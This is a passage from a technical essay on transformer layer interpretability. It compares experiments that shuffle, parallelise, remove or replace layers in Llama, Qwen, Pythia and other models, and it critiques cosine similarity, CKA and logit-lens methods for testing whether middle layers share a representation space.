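Sun and colleagues average the outputs of the $M$ parallel layers, which divides each layer's update by $M$. Looping may help simply by making the total update larger again. If the layers produced the same updates on every pass, $k$ passes would add $k/M$ of their sum. With ten layers, one pass would add 10% of the sum and three passes would add 30%.

Sun and colleagues also varied the number of passes and found that the best number grew roughly in proportion to $M$, except when they ran nearly all of the model's layers in parallel. Both the shrinkage account and their own predict this proportionality, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Under the shrinkage account, it takes about $M$ passes to restore the full sum. Under theirs, layers depend on each other's contributions, and a chain of $M$ such layers could take up to $M$ passes to complete.

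The exception is a "block" of one layer, where looping made the scores worse. With one layer there is nothing to average, so a single pass is the intact model, while three passes overshoot by applying the centre layer three times.

We can separate the two accounts by adding up the parallel updates without dividing by $M$ and running the block once. Calvo González and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B.

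| Change to Llama 2 7B | Layers affected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6.2 |
| Shuffled | 15 to 25 | 9.1 |
| Parallel, summed | 17 to 27 | 9.3 |
| Neighbours in parallel pairs, summed | 4 to 29 | 9.1 |

Summed parallel layers did about as well as shuffled ones, and Calvo González and colleagues found the same for other stretches of layers. Sun and colleagues found that averaged parallel layers did worse than both shuffled and reversed ones. The two groups used different measures and tested different stretches, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, averaging shrinks the layers' updates, which probably explains much of its worse performance.

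Calvo González and colleagues also deleted stretches of layers. In their heatmap of the results, perplexity began to rise significantly after only a few deletions. Deleting a single layer raised perplexity more than running two neighbours in parallel did. The 2024 experiments also found that running layers in parallel worked better than skipping them, but here the updates were of normal size.

Running 13 pairs of layers in parallel covers 26 of the 32 layers and cuts the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19, but it removes far fewer connections than running ten layers in parallel. The ten-layer block loses all 45 connections between its layers. The paired version loses only the 13 connections within pairs, and each pair still receives the output of all earlier pairs. Average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose by 0.38 in the paired version and 0.41 in the ten-layer version, so the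 increase per missing connection was about three times as large with pairs. Neighbouring layers may depend on each other more than distant layers do, or the connections in the first half of the model, which only the paired version disturbs, may matter more.

### Interchange and replacement in newer models

Garcia's 2026 comparison of interchange and replacement covers more recent models and individual pairs of layers. It's a single-author preprint, so the figures need independent confirmation. The amount of text used also differs between models, from 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B to 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so comparisons within a model are more reliable than comparisons between models. Layer numbers start from 0.

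| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| Pairs tested for replacement | All 276 | 31 neighbouring pairs | 102 pairs, up to three layers apart |
| Lowest replacement KL | 0.036 (layers 4 and 5) | 0.005 (layers 11 and 12) | 0.171 (layers 15 and 17) |
| Lowest interchange KL | About 0.036 | 0.001 (layers 25 and 26) | 0.056 (layers 25 and 26) |
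| Perplexity increase after removing one layer | 5.1% (layer 5) | 9.2% (layer 11 or 25) | 2.5% (layer 17) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, interchanging two neighbouring layers did less damage than copying one over the other for all 31 pairs, with a KL divergence about 0.3 times as large on average. The contrast was sharper in Qwen3-8B, where interchanging layers 25 and 26 gave a KL divergence of 0.056 and copying one over the other gave 0.334. Of the 102 pairs, 18 had a KL divergence below 0.10 when interchanged, but none did when one layer was copied over the other, so these layers tolerate reordering even though they can't replace each other.

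This is consistent with middle layers performing different functions and their exact order mattering less. But we can't tell from it, or from the harmless swap in toy A, whether the layers share a representation space.

A model can tolerate the interchange of neighbouring layers much better than the interchange of layers even a modest distance apart. In Qwen3-8B, interchange did about half as much damage as replacement for neighbouring layers, but nearly as much for layers three apart. Interchanging layers 10 and 13 also changes their order relative to layers 11 and 12, so it puts five pairs out of order, compared with one pair when neighbours are interchanged.

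Replacement and removal can be roughly compared because the KL divergence equals the increase in average loss when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the text. Removing layer 17 of Qwen3-8B raises the average loss by about 0.025, far less than the KL divergence of 0.171 for replacement between layers 15 and 17. As with Llama 2, replacing a layer with another seems to do more harm than removing it. Llama 3.1 8B shows the reverse. Removing layer 11 raises the loss by about 0.088, but replacement between layers 11 and 12 gives a KL divergence of only 0.005, even in the worse direction. In GPT-2 Medium the two figures are close, at 0.050 for removing layer 5 and 0.036 for replacement between layers 4 and 5. Garcia measured removal and replacement on different texts, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between Qwen and Llama is large.

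If these figures hold up, repeating a single layer is not always worse than skipping it. Layers 11 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B may be similar enough that one can run in the other's place, but the model still performs much worse when one is skipped, so similar layers are not necessarily redundant.

Layers with similar functions don't necessarily have similar weights. When Garcia merged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677%, compared with 5.1% for deleting layer 5. The layers share a residual stream, but each MLP's internal units can be in any order, so averaging two MLPs mixes unrelated units. In Llama 2 7B, Calvo González and colleagues found that merging did about as much damage as pruning. They also suggest that merging does damage because it averages matrices that started from different initial values.

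### Which layers can a model lose?

Garcia then used the two scores to choose which layers to remove. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers that interchange easily raised perplexity by 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for three random layers and 48.1% for three layers with low replacement scores. Removing five layers raised it by 45.4% when they were chosen by interchange score and by 116.5% when they were chosen by replacement score.

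In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing which layers to remove by their interchange scores worked no better than using replacement scores. Removing three layers raised perplexity by 40.3% with interchange scores, 39.1% with replacement scores and 40.4% with random choice. Removing five raised it by about 85% with either score and 142% with random choice. So being able to swap two layers doesn't reliably show that the model can do without them.

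Garcia argues that if swapping two layers does little harm, neither depends much on the other, so their combined effect is nearly the sum of their separate updates and the weaker layer can be removed. But layers can be swappable and still depend on each other. In the earlier example, doubling and tripling a number gives the same result in either order, yet the amount each step adds depends on which comes first. Garcia acknowledges that the argument gives no guarantee and relies on the removal results to support it. Those results are strong for Qwen3-8B and weak for Llama 3.1 8B.

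Removing several layers together also harms the model more than it would if the layers were independent. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time worsens performance by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which add up to 17.0%. Removing all three together worsens it by 22.3%. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because deleting one of two copies does little harm until the other is deleted too. Accumulating damage would also produce it, because each deletion gives the remaining layers a less familiar input. Garcia favours this second explanation.

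Models tolerate changes to some middle layers better than others, so an average over the middle layers can hide one that the model can't easily replace. Removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9%, about thirty times the increase from removing layer 17. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Garcia found a sharp peak in the replacement score at layer 13, with a group of similar layers on each side.

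### How much do later layers depend on earlier ones?

The damage from reordering depends on how strongly the layers respond to one another. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, using ten maths problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem normally, then ran it again with one layer skipped, and recorded how the updates of all later layers changed. For a later layer $l$, they calculated

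$$\frac{\|g_l(x) - g_l(\bar{x})\|}{\|g_l(x)\|},$$

where $x$ is the layer's normal input and $\bar{x}$ is its input after the skip. A value of 0 means that the later layer writes exactly what it would have written anyway. At a value of 1, the change in its update is as long as the update itself.

Skipping a layer changed the updates made by later layers a lot if the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but only a little if it was in the second half. Skipping a second-half layer still affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping a first-half layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers do important work, mostly independently of each other.

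The value recorded for each pair of layers is the largest change over all tokens and problems, not the average. This makes the low values in the second half more convincing, since even the most affected token changed little. But a few unusual tokens could produce the high values in the first half, so those are harder to interpret.

In the second half, the model resembles toy A, which tolerates reordering without a common code. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation here, because skipping these layers changes the prediction. The ten-layer stretches that Calvo González and colleagues shuffled and ran in parallel lie mostly or entirely in the second half of Llama 2 7B, so weak dependence between layers could explain much of what they found. But the boundary may not fall at the same relative depth in both models. Sun and colleagues centred their stretches on the middle, so theirs included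 layers from both halves.

Csordás and colleagues also found a possible reason for the weak dependence. The residual stream grows quickly with depth, but the updates that layers add to it grow more slowly. The updates stay about the same size relative to the stream through the first half of the layers, drop sharply around the middle, and rise again only in the last few layers. Because each layer normalises its input, small updates to a large stream have little effect on later layers.

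Csordás and colleagues tested how much individual layers depend on each other by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, while keeping the updates of the layers in between unchanged. The effect was small for most pairs but strong for a few scattered ones, whose two layers were not always close together. Some of the strong effects may come from mechanisms such as induction heads, in which attention heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. If dependence is concentrated in a few pairs, the damage from a shuffle will depend heavily on whether it reverses those pairs, and averaging over many shuffles will hide large differences among individual ones.

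They also skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and looked for changes at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. This suggests that the second half works mainly on the current prediction and produces little that later tokens use.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeats this last test on protein models, which process sequences of amino acids. Skipping early layers again changed later ones more than skipping late layers did. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, a family of protein models, a large share of the second half could be skipped with little effect on the layers after it. So the split between the halves also appears outside language models, though models that don't generate their sequences from left to right had a second region of weak influence among the early layers.

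### Larger blocks

Swapping neighbouring layers tests only local changes in order. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes swapping blocks of one, two, four or eight layers while keeping the order within each block. In conventionally trained models, swapping single layers did little damage except at the input. Accuracy fell quickly as the blocks got larger, and swapping blocks of eight in the middle reduced it to chance. Models that gained layers during training, by contrast, lost relatively little accuracy with blocks of up to four and stayed above chance with blocks of eight.

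Swapping two adjacent blocks of $k$ layers puts $k^2$ pairs of layers in the wrong order, which is one pair for single layers, 16 for blocks of four and 64 for blocks of eight. The rapid decline is therefore compatible with a small error from each pair. We can also infer little from a successful swap of two neighbouring layers, because the same model may fail completely when larger blocks in its middle are swapped.

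### Which tasks suffer most?

The summary scores of Sun and colleagues are medians across benchmarks, so they don't reflect how far the lowest score fell. Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell most steeply under most interventions, while those on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell less. When layers were run in parallel and their outputs averaged, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between reasoning and "semantic" tasks. A problem that needs several steps inside one forward pass would depend on the order of the layers, because later layers have to use the results of earlier ones. In their example, Llama 2 has to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. With five middle layers run in parallel, the model set out the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong. It multiplied $16.50 by 3 and got $50.50 instead of $49.50, and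 gave the total as $192.50 instead of $243.

The format of the task is another possible cause. GSM8K requires a long written solution with an exact final answer, so one wrong token can make the rest of the solution wrong. If each of 100 tokens had a 99% chance of being right, all 100 would be right only 37% of the time. In HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the model chooses between a few given answers, so it can become much less certain and still rank the right one highest.

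Garcia's removal results suggest that answer format matters. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B kept about 96% of its original accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy (the easier part of ARC), but only 75% on LAMBADA, which involves no arithmetic but requires one exact word. Reordering layers may affect tasks differently from removing them. In the block swaps in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, accuracy generally fell less on LAMBADA than on a task that requires tracking the values of variables. Accuracy on ARC fell steeply in the experiments on Llama 2, even though ARC is multiple-choice. The loss on GSM8K probably comes partly from the need for exact answers and partly from broken chains of computation.

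### Models that tolerate less

Pythia is the clearest exception among the language models. Sun and colleagues found Pythia 6.9B less robust than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, especially to changes in layer order. Lad and colleagues found Pythia models less robust than GPT-2 models. They suspect that GPT-2 benefits from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so may encourage redundancy. GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Garcia found that removing the five layers chosen by interchange scores raised perplexity by 378% in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 45% in Qwen3-8B, although five layers are a larger share of Pythia's 24 than of Qwen's 36.

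Pythia's architecture may also contribute. The attention and MLP sublayers of each Pythia layer run in parallel, so an MLP can use attention output only from earlier layers. In Llama 2, an MLP can also use the attention output of its own layer, and that connection survives when the whole layer moves. Some computations that fit within one Llama 2 layer must therefore span two Pythia layers, where reordering can disrupt them. This explanation remains a conjecture because none of these comparisons isolates this difference from the many others between the models.

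A recent model for tables shows even larger losses. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-3, a 53-million-parameter transformer that predicts the labels of new rows in a table from labelled examples. Across 60 datasets, shuffling its 24 main layers lowered average accuracy from .806 to .650, and reversing them lowered it to .682. The trained order did better than the shuffled order on 58 datasets and the reversed order on 56.

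These scores are not rescaled against guessing, so it's hard to say how much of the model's ability survived. If guessing gave an average accuracy of .5, for example, the shuffled model would keep about half of its original advantage over guessing. The reversal covered every layer, and the shuffle appears to have done so too, which makes this test harsher than those on Llama 2, where the sensitive first and last layers stayed in place. Reversal also did less damage than shuffling here, whereas it did more on Llama 2.

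Gong and colleagues also applied the model's original decoder after each layer. Accuracy was .804 after only three layers and .874 after all 24. Stopping after three layers therefore lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, while shuffling and reversing the layers lowered it by 16 and 12. The two experiments used different groups of datasets, but in this model, running every layer in the wrong order may well be worse than leaving most of them out. That would count against the shared-space explanation, but stopping early also keeps the first three layers in their original positions, while reordering moves them. A fair test would hold the outer layers fixed and compare reordering with skipping in the middle layers alone.

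Repeating one layer also reduced TabPFN-3's accuracy, by an average of 8.8 percentage points on ten datasets. The effect ranged from a 31-point loss on one dataset to a small gain on another. Repetition was the most damaging change in Llama 2. There is no sign of this in TabPFN-3, though again the datasets differ from those in the shuffling experiment.

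## Do high similarity scores show that layers share a space?

High similarity scores don't by themselves show that layers share a space. Reordering experiments test for a shared space indirectly, through the damage to a model's output, but we can also compare the layers' vectors directly. If the middle layers use the same directions for the same content, the residual stream should look similar throughout the middle layers, and by the usual measures it does. But residual connections alone would make it look similar, and the measures can give near-perfect scores to vectors that a displaced layer couldn't use.

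### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. If a token's residual stream is $x$ after one layer and $y$ after another,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect the score. To compare two layers, researchers calculate the score for each token and take the average.

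Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two layers over many tokens at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' vectors, with one row per token, after subtracting each column's average. In the linear version that *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) sets out an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. For each layer, take the dot product of every pair of centred token vectors. This gives a table of which tokens lie close together in that layer. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

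The tables contain only dot products between vectors in the same layer, so rotating a layer's whole space leaves CKA unchanged. *Sliding-Window Merging* counts this among the measure's main advantages. It helps when comparing separately trained networks, which needn't use the same coordinates. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), for example, uses CKA to compare models trained from different random seeds, and notes that a high score doesn't identify which features the models share. Within one transformer, the same property is a drawback, because each layer reads the residual stream through fixed weights and nothing rotates the vector back before a displaced layer reads it.

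The examples below show how similarity scores can fail to reflect how much of its input a layer could use. In each example, a layer has learned to read the first set of vectors and then receives the second. The CKA values apply when there are many tokens and the varying content is spread evenly over the same number of directions in each set.

| How the second set differs from the first | Cosine | CKA | Can the layer still read the content? |
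|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector is twice as long | 1 | 1 | Yes, after normalisation |
| Every pair of coordinates $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$ | 0 | 1 | No |
| A plural marker with 1% of the squared length moves to an empty coordinate | 0.99 | 1 | All except the marker |
| Unrelated new content, three times as long, joins the old at right angles | 0.32 | About 0.1 | Yes, but the old content is relatively weaker |
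| A constant vector with 90% of the squared length stays, and the rest is unrelated | 0.90 | About 0 | No |

In the second row, CKA is 1 even though the layer receives $-b$ instead of $a$. The third row is more misleading, because both scores are near 1 and the marker is still unreadable. A feature can take up very little of the residual stream and still matter a great deal. For example, whether a subject is singular or plural determines the form of its verb.

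### One large block in the middle

Sun and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity between every pair of layers in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and BERT-Large. The middle layers were highly similar to one another, and even the fourth layer from the bottom was highly similar to the fourth from the top. A few layers at each end differed from the middle. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, layer 0 was on its own, layers 1 to 3 formed a group, and the last one or two layers differed from the middle. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may have three representation spaces, one each for its beginning, middle and end.

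Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters showed similar groups when tested on 100 passages from LAMBADA. Even the 70-million-parameter model had clear boundaries, and the ending group was a single layer at every size. It is less clear how the beginning group changes with size, because the paper first reports that its share of the layers shrinks as the models grow, then that the number of beginning layers grows in proportion to depth, which would keep that share constant.

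Sun and colleagues say that a high cosine similarity may suggest a shared space, but that a low one is stronger evidence that the spaces are not shared. Even a low score is weak evidence, though. In the fourth row of the table, the similarity is only 0.32 because later layers added a lot of new content, but everything the first layer wrote is still there in the same directions.

### How residual connections raise the scores

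Each layer adds its update to the vector it receives, so most of the old vector survives. Suppose the update is 0.2 times as long as the stream and at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new vector has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.04}$, and its cosine similarity with the old one is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.04}} \approx 0.98.$$

After ten such updates, at right angles to each other and each 0.2 times the original length, the similarity is still $1/\sqrt{1.4} \approx 0.85$. In a 32-layer model, the fourth layer from the top comes 25 layers after the fourth from the bottom, and 25 of these updates would leave a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. We have assumed nothing about what the updates mean or whether any layer can use another's output.

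Two random vectors are the wrong baseline for a score of 0.71 between two points on the same residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 2 7B's residual stream, random vectors typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A fairer baseline would be the similarity that remains when every update keeps its real length but points in a random direction.

More generally, an update of relative length $\rho$ at an angle $\theta$ to the stream lowers the cosine similarity by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\sin^2\theta$ when $\rho$ is small, so halving the update's length cuts the drop to a quarter. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026), a post on a personal blog, derives a formula of the same form for CKA. Residual connections therefore keep CKA high too when updates are small, even though CKA centres the activations and compares tokens with each other.

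The same problem affects tests of whether each layer's output is nearly a linear function of its input. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) fitted the best linear map between the vectors at neighbouring layers and got scores of about 0.99, where 1 means a perfect fit. The relationship was less linear when they removed the residual part and looked only at the updates, and they attribute the high scores to the small size of the updates. A rough calculation supports this. If the update is 0.1 times as long as the stream and no linear map can predict any of it, copying the input leaves an error of about 1% of the squared length, which gives a score of 0.99. The step between layers can therefore be nearly linear even if the update is not linear at all.

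### Common directions and very large values

Cosine similarity also rises if all the vectors share a large component. Researchers call a representation anisotropic when its vectors cluster around certain directions instead of spreading evenly. In a 2024 paper that Sun and colleagues cite, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot argue that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention.

Suppose 90% of every vector's squared length comes from one constant vector, shared by all tokens at both layers, and the remaining 10% is unrelated between the layers. The average cosine similarity between a token's vectors at the two layers is 0.90, even though everything that distinguishes one token from another has changed. Comparing tokens at one layer with different tokens at the other can detect this. If their average similarity is also 0.90, the score reflects only the constant vector.

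A few very large values can also produce high similarity scores. In some language models, a handful of coordinates are far larger than the rest on certain tokens, often the first token of the text, and stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates where one is fixed at 100 and the others vary around zero with a typical size of 1, the fixed coordinate contributes 10,000 to the squared length and the others together contribute about 4,095. If two layers match only in that coordinate and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity is $10{,}000 / 14{,}095 \approx 0.71$.

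Subtracting each layer's average vector before calculating the cosine, known as centring, removes anything constant across tokens. Sun and colleagues don't describe doing this, so some of the similarity they found among middle layers may come from a component that all tokens share. Centring helps less when only some tokens have the large values, because the average then represents neither those tokens nor the rest accurately.

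### When CKA is unreliable

CKA centres the vectors, so a constant component can't raise its score. But according to *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025), Davari and colleagues found in 2022 that CKA is sensitive to outliers and can give counter-intuitive results.

CKA can be very sensitive to a single long vector. Suppose 1,000 tokens have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over ten directions, and their arrangements at two layers are unrelated. CKA is about 0.01. If one token's vector becomes 30 times as long at both layers, in a direction that no other token uses, CKA rises to about 0.89, although the other 999 tokens are as unrelated as before. A token's dot product with itself grows with the square of its length, and CKA multiplies the two layers' dot products together, so this token counts $30^4 = 810{,}000$ times as much as an ordinary one. A first token with very large values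 could dominate the score in the same way.

CKA is also too high when there are few tokens. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with $n$ tokens and $p$ equally variable directions, its value is roughly

$$\frac{p}{p + n}.$$

With 4,096 directions and 100 tokens, the expected CKA score for two layers with unrelated random activations is 0.98. With 40,000 tokens, it falls to 0.09. When there are far more directions than tokens, nearly all tokens are at right angles to one another in both layers, so the two tables of dot products look alike. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the bias is smaller, but it can still matter. *The System Prompt Illusion*, which compares a model's representations of the same query under different instructions, calculates CKA separately for each query and averages over 100 queries. Short queries would raise this average.

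### Using the two measures together

A rotation between layers would lower cosine similarity without affecting CKA, so comparing the two measures can help detect one. *Tracing Representation Progression* makes this comparison in DeiT-S, a small image-classifying transformer with 384-dimensional vectors, trained on two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. After the average vector is subtracted, each layer's cosine similarity to the last layer follows the same trend as its CKA. The paper concludes that there is little or no rotation between layers and attributes this to the residual connections.

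This is better evidence for grade (a), common coordinates, than either score alone. High cosine similarity after centring already shows that most of the variation between tokens lies in the same directions at both layers. CKA is most useful when cosine similarity is low. In that case, a high CKA means the layers probably hold similar content in rotated form, while a low CKA means the content itself has changed.

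But checking that trends match is a looser test than checking that values match, and it could easily miss a small rotation. In the table, moving the plural marker to a new coordinate barely changed either score. An image classifier may also behave differently from a language model.

The centred scores in the same experiments don't always form a large block of similar layers. In the model trained on CIFAR-10, the higher layers were all similar to one another. In the ImageNet model, similarity fell quickly even between neighbouring layers, and the representations in distant layers were almost orthogonal. So residual connections don't guarantee a large block, because updates can accumulate over many layers and replace most of the earlier representation.

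*Tracing Representation Progression* also proves that similarity to any later layer rises steadily with depth if training has led the vectors along a kind of shortest path from the first layer to the last. The paper notes that real networks may not meet this condition exactly. Still, the theorem gives another reason to expect neighbouring layers to be similar in a network that changes its vectors smoothly, even if each layer works only at its own point on the path.

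### Do similar layers behave alike?

If similarity scores showed which layers do interchangeable work, they should help us choose layers a model can do without. Garcia tested this in Qwen3-8B by removing layers according to different scores, including CKA and Block Influence. Block Influence is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, so a layer with a low value barely changes the residual stream's direction. The table gives the increase in perplexity.

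| Layers removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by CKA | Chosen by Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 19.5% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 24.3% | 20.3% |

For a single removal, CKA selected layer 7, while interchange and Block Influence both selected layer 17. Removing a randomly chosen layer, layer 10, raised perplexity by 6.6%, so CKA did worse than chance. It also did worse than a random choice of three layers, which raised perplexity by 17.2%. However, each random result comes from only one set of layers, so the comparison with chance is weak.

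Block Influence matched the interchange score when one layer was removed but did worse as more layers were removed. Removing the five layers it selected from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 259.8%, compared with 45.4% for the five selected by interchange. Part of this gap arises because Block Influence tends to select layers that are close together. When Garcia required the five layers to be spread out, perplexity rose by only 60.6%.

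Block Influence did worse still in Llama 3.1 8B. It selected layers 2, 3 and 5, and removing them raised perplexity by 489.5%, compared with 40.4% for three random layers. These early layers barely change the residual stream's direction, but the model depends heavily on them. One possible explanation, which Garcia didn't test, is that a large constant component keeps the cosine similarity high even when a layer rewrites much of the remaining content.

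Similarity scores still carry some information about which layers can be removed. In Pythia 1.4B, removing one layer chosen by CKA raised perplexity by 18.1%, compared with an average of 74.1% over five random choices. Across the model's layers, the rank correlation between CKA scores and how much removing each layer degraded the model was 0.53, compared with 0.72 for scores based on interchange. (A rank correlation of 1 means two identical orderings, and 0 means no relation.) In Qwen3-8B, the correlations were 0.35 for CKA and 0.57 for interchange.

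These results count against the assumption that a layer does little of importance if it leaves the stream looking similar. They also give a reason to be wary of drawing stronger conclusions from the same scores. The experiments don't directly test whether layers share a space, because they remove layers, and layers can use the same coordinates and still do different work.

### Do the blocks match the tolerant layers?

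Sun and colleagues found that the similarity matrix for Llama 2 7B agrees with the results of skipping and swapping layers. The model can skip or swap layers inside the middle block with limited damage, but it is sensitive to changes in the layers outside it. They consider this agreement stronger evidence than high similarity alone that the middle layers share a representation. It also answers part of the objection about residual connections, which run through the whole model and so can't by themselves explain why the ends differ from the middle.

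However, the blocks and the tolerance could line up because both depend on update size, whether or not the layers share a code. A large update relative to the stream lowers the similarity between a layer's input and output more than a small one does, and skipping it does more damage. In the earlier measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, updates became small relative to the stream around the middle of the model and grew again in the last few layers.

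The layers at the ends may also respond more strongly to changes in their input. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia estimated average Jacobian norms of 17.7 for the first layer and 2.2 for the last, both higher than for any layer in between. A strong response makes order matter more and makes it easier for a layer to change the stream sharply. This again links similarity to tolerance without requiring the middle layers to share a space.

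In GPT-2 Medium, similarity largely fails to predict tolerance within the middle layers, as we might expect it to if the match reflected how well layers can use one another's output. Garcia compared Block Influence with a score based on replacing layers. The two scores agreed closely on the importance of the layers at the ends, with a correlation of 0.96, but their rankings of the removable middle layers had a rank correlation of only 0.14, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their agreement over the whole model therefore comes mostly from the contrast between the ends and the middle. Replacement is a stricter test than reordering, so similarity might still predict damage from reordering better than it predicts damage from replacement.

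One block can also contain layers that do different kinds of work. Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages. The first combines nearby tokens into words and names, and the second builds features from the context. The third starts around the halfway point and begins to turn these features into predictions, which the last sharpens. The boundaries are fuzzy, and they call their evidence tentative. But if they are right, the middle block in Llama 2 spans a major change in what the layers do. The layers could still share coordinates across that change, but a layer from one side would be less likely to be able to do its work on a vector from the other.

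The Pythia models are another reason to doubt that high similarity scores show a shared space. They have clear similarity blocks at almost every size, yet Pythia 6.9B tolerated reordering less well than Llama 2 7B in the reordering experiments. We evidently can't predict how much reordering a model can withstand from a visible middle block.

A stricter comparison would replace the visual match between two plots with numbers. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) offers a way to locate the boundaries. If $M_\ell$ is the row of CKA scores between layer $\ell$ and all the layers, the boundary score between neighbours is

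$$\delta_\ell = \|M_{\ell+1} - M_\ell\|_2,$$

and a large peak marks a point where the pattern of similarities changes abruptly. An experimenter could check whether these peaks fall where reordering suddenly becomes more damaging, and whether they still predict the damage after accounting for the relative size of each layer's update. If they didn't, the similarity blocks would tell us little beyond where the updates are small.

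## Can one decoder read every middle layer?

A language model uses its decoder only once, on the last residual stream, but we can apply the same decoder after any layer. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, this gives the prediction

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{LN}(h_\ell)).$$

Here $\text{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation, the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers call this decoder the logit lens. A lens is any decoder that turns an intermediate residual stream into a prediction over the vocabulary.

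The last residual stream is $h_\ell$ plus the updates of all later layers, so the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a small correction for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, which are fitted while the model stays unchanged. The fit minimises the KL divergence from the model's final prediction, not from the true next token, so it doesn't reward the map for learning anything that the model hasn't learned.

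### What would success or failure mean?

A logit lens that worked at every depth would support grade (a), common coordinates, though only for next-token information. If each layer needed its own map, that would suggest the coordinates drift, but a fitted map can also correct problems other than a change of coordinates.

| Difference between layer $\ell$ and the last layer | What the fitted map does | Same coordinates? |
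|---|---|---|
| Later layers add the same average vector to every token's stream | $b_\ell$ supplies the average | Yes |
| The same content lies in different directions | $A_\ell$ moves it into the final directions | No |
| Later layers have not yet computed the content | $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ approximate the missing computation | Unclear |

The logit lens can be badly wrong just because it omits the average change that later layers make. Suppose those layers add 5 to the logit of "the" for every text. The odds the logit lens gives "the" are then too low by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, even if every direction means the same thing at both depths.

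Another problem with the logit lens is that it tests whether a middle layer matches the last one, while the shared-space explanation only requires the middle layers to match each other. If layers 8 to 24 all kept the plural marker in one coordinate and the last layers moved it to another, the logit lens would miss the marker throughout the middle, but a map fitted at layer 10 would still work at layer 20. We would expect this pattern if, as Sun and colleagues suggest, the beginning, middle and end of a model have separate spaces. So we learn more from moving a fitted map between middle layers than from the logit lens.

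### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where its predictions move fairly steadily toward the model's final prediction with depth. Belrose and colleagues found it much less reliable on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next one. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even when extended to run the model's last layer as well.

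They also measured how far the lens favours some tokens over others. For each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared this average with the average of the model's final predictions. The KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens's average probability for a token was typically wrong by a factor of 16 to 32. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two separate models, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

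This bias could come entirely from missing averages, so it doesn't show that the coordinates change. But Belrose and colleagues also found evidence of drift that a missing average can't explain. They computed the covariance matrix of the residual stream at each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix records how much the stream varies along each coordinate and which coordinates vary together, after subtracting the average. They then compared the matrices of two layers, $C$ and $D$, with

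$$\frac{\langle C, D \rangle_F}{\|C\|_F \|D\|_F},$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices when we treat each as one long list of numbers.

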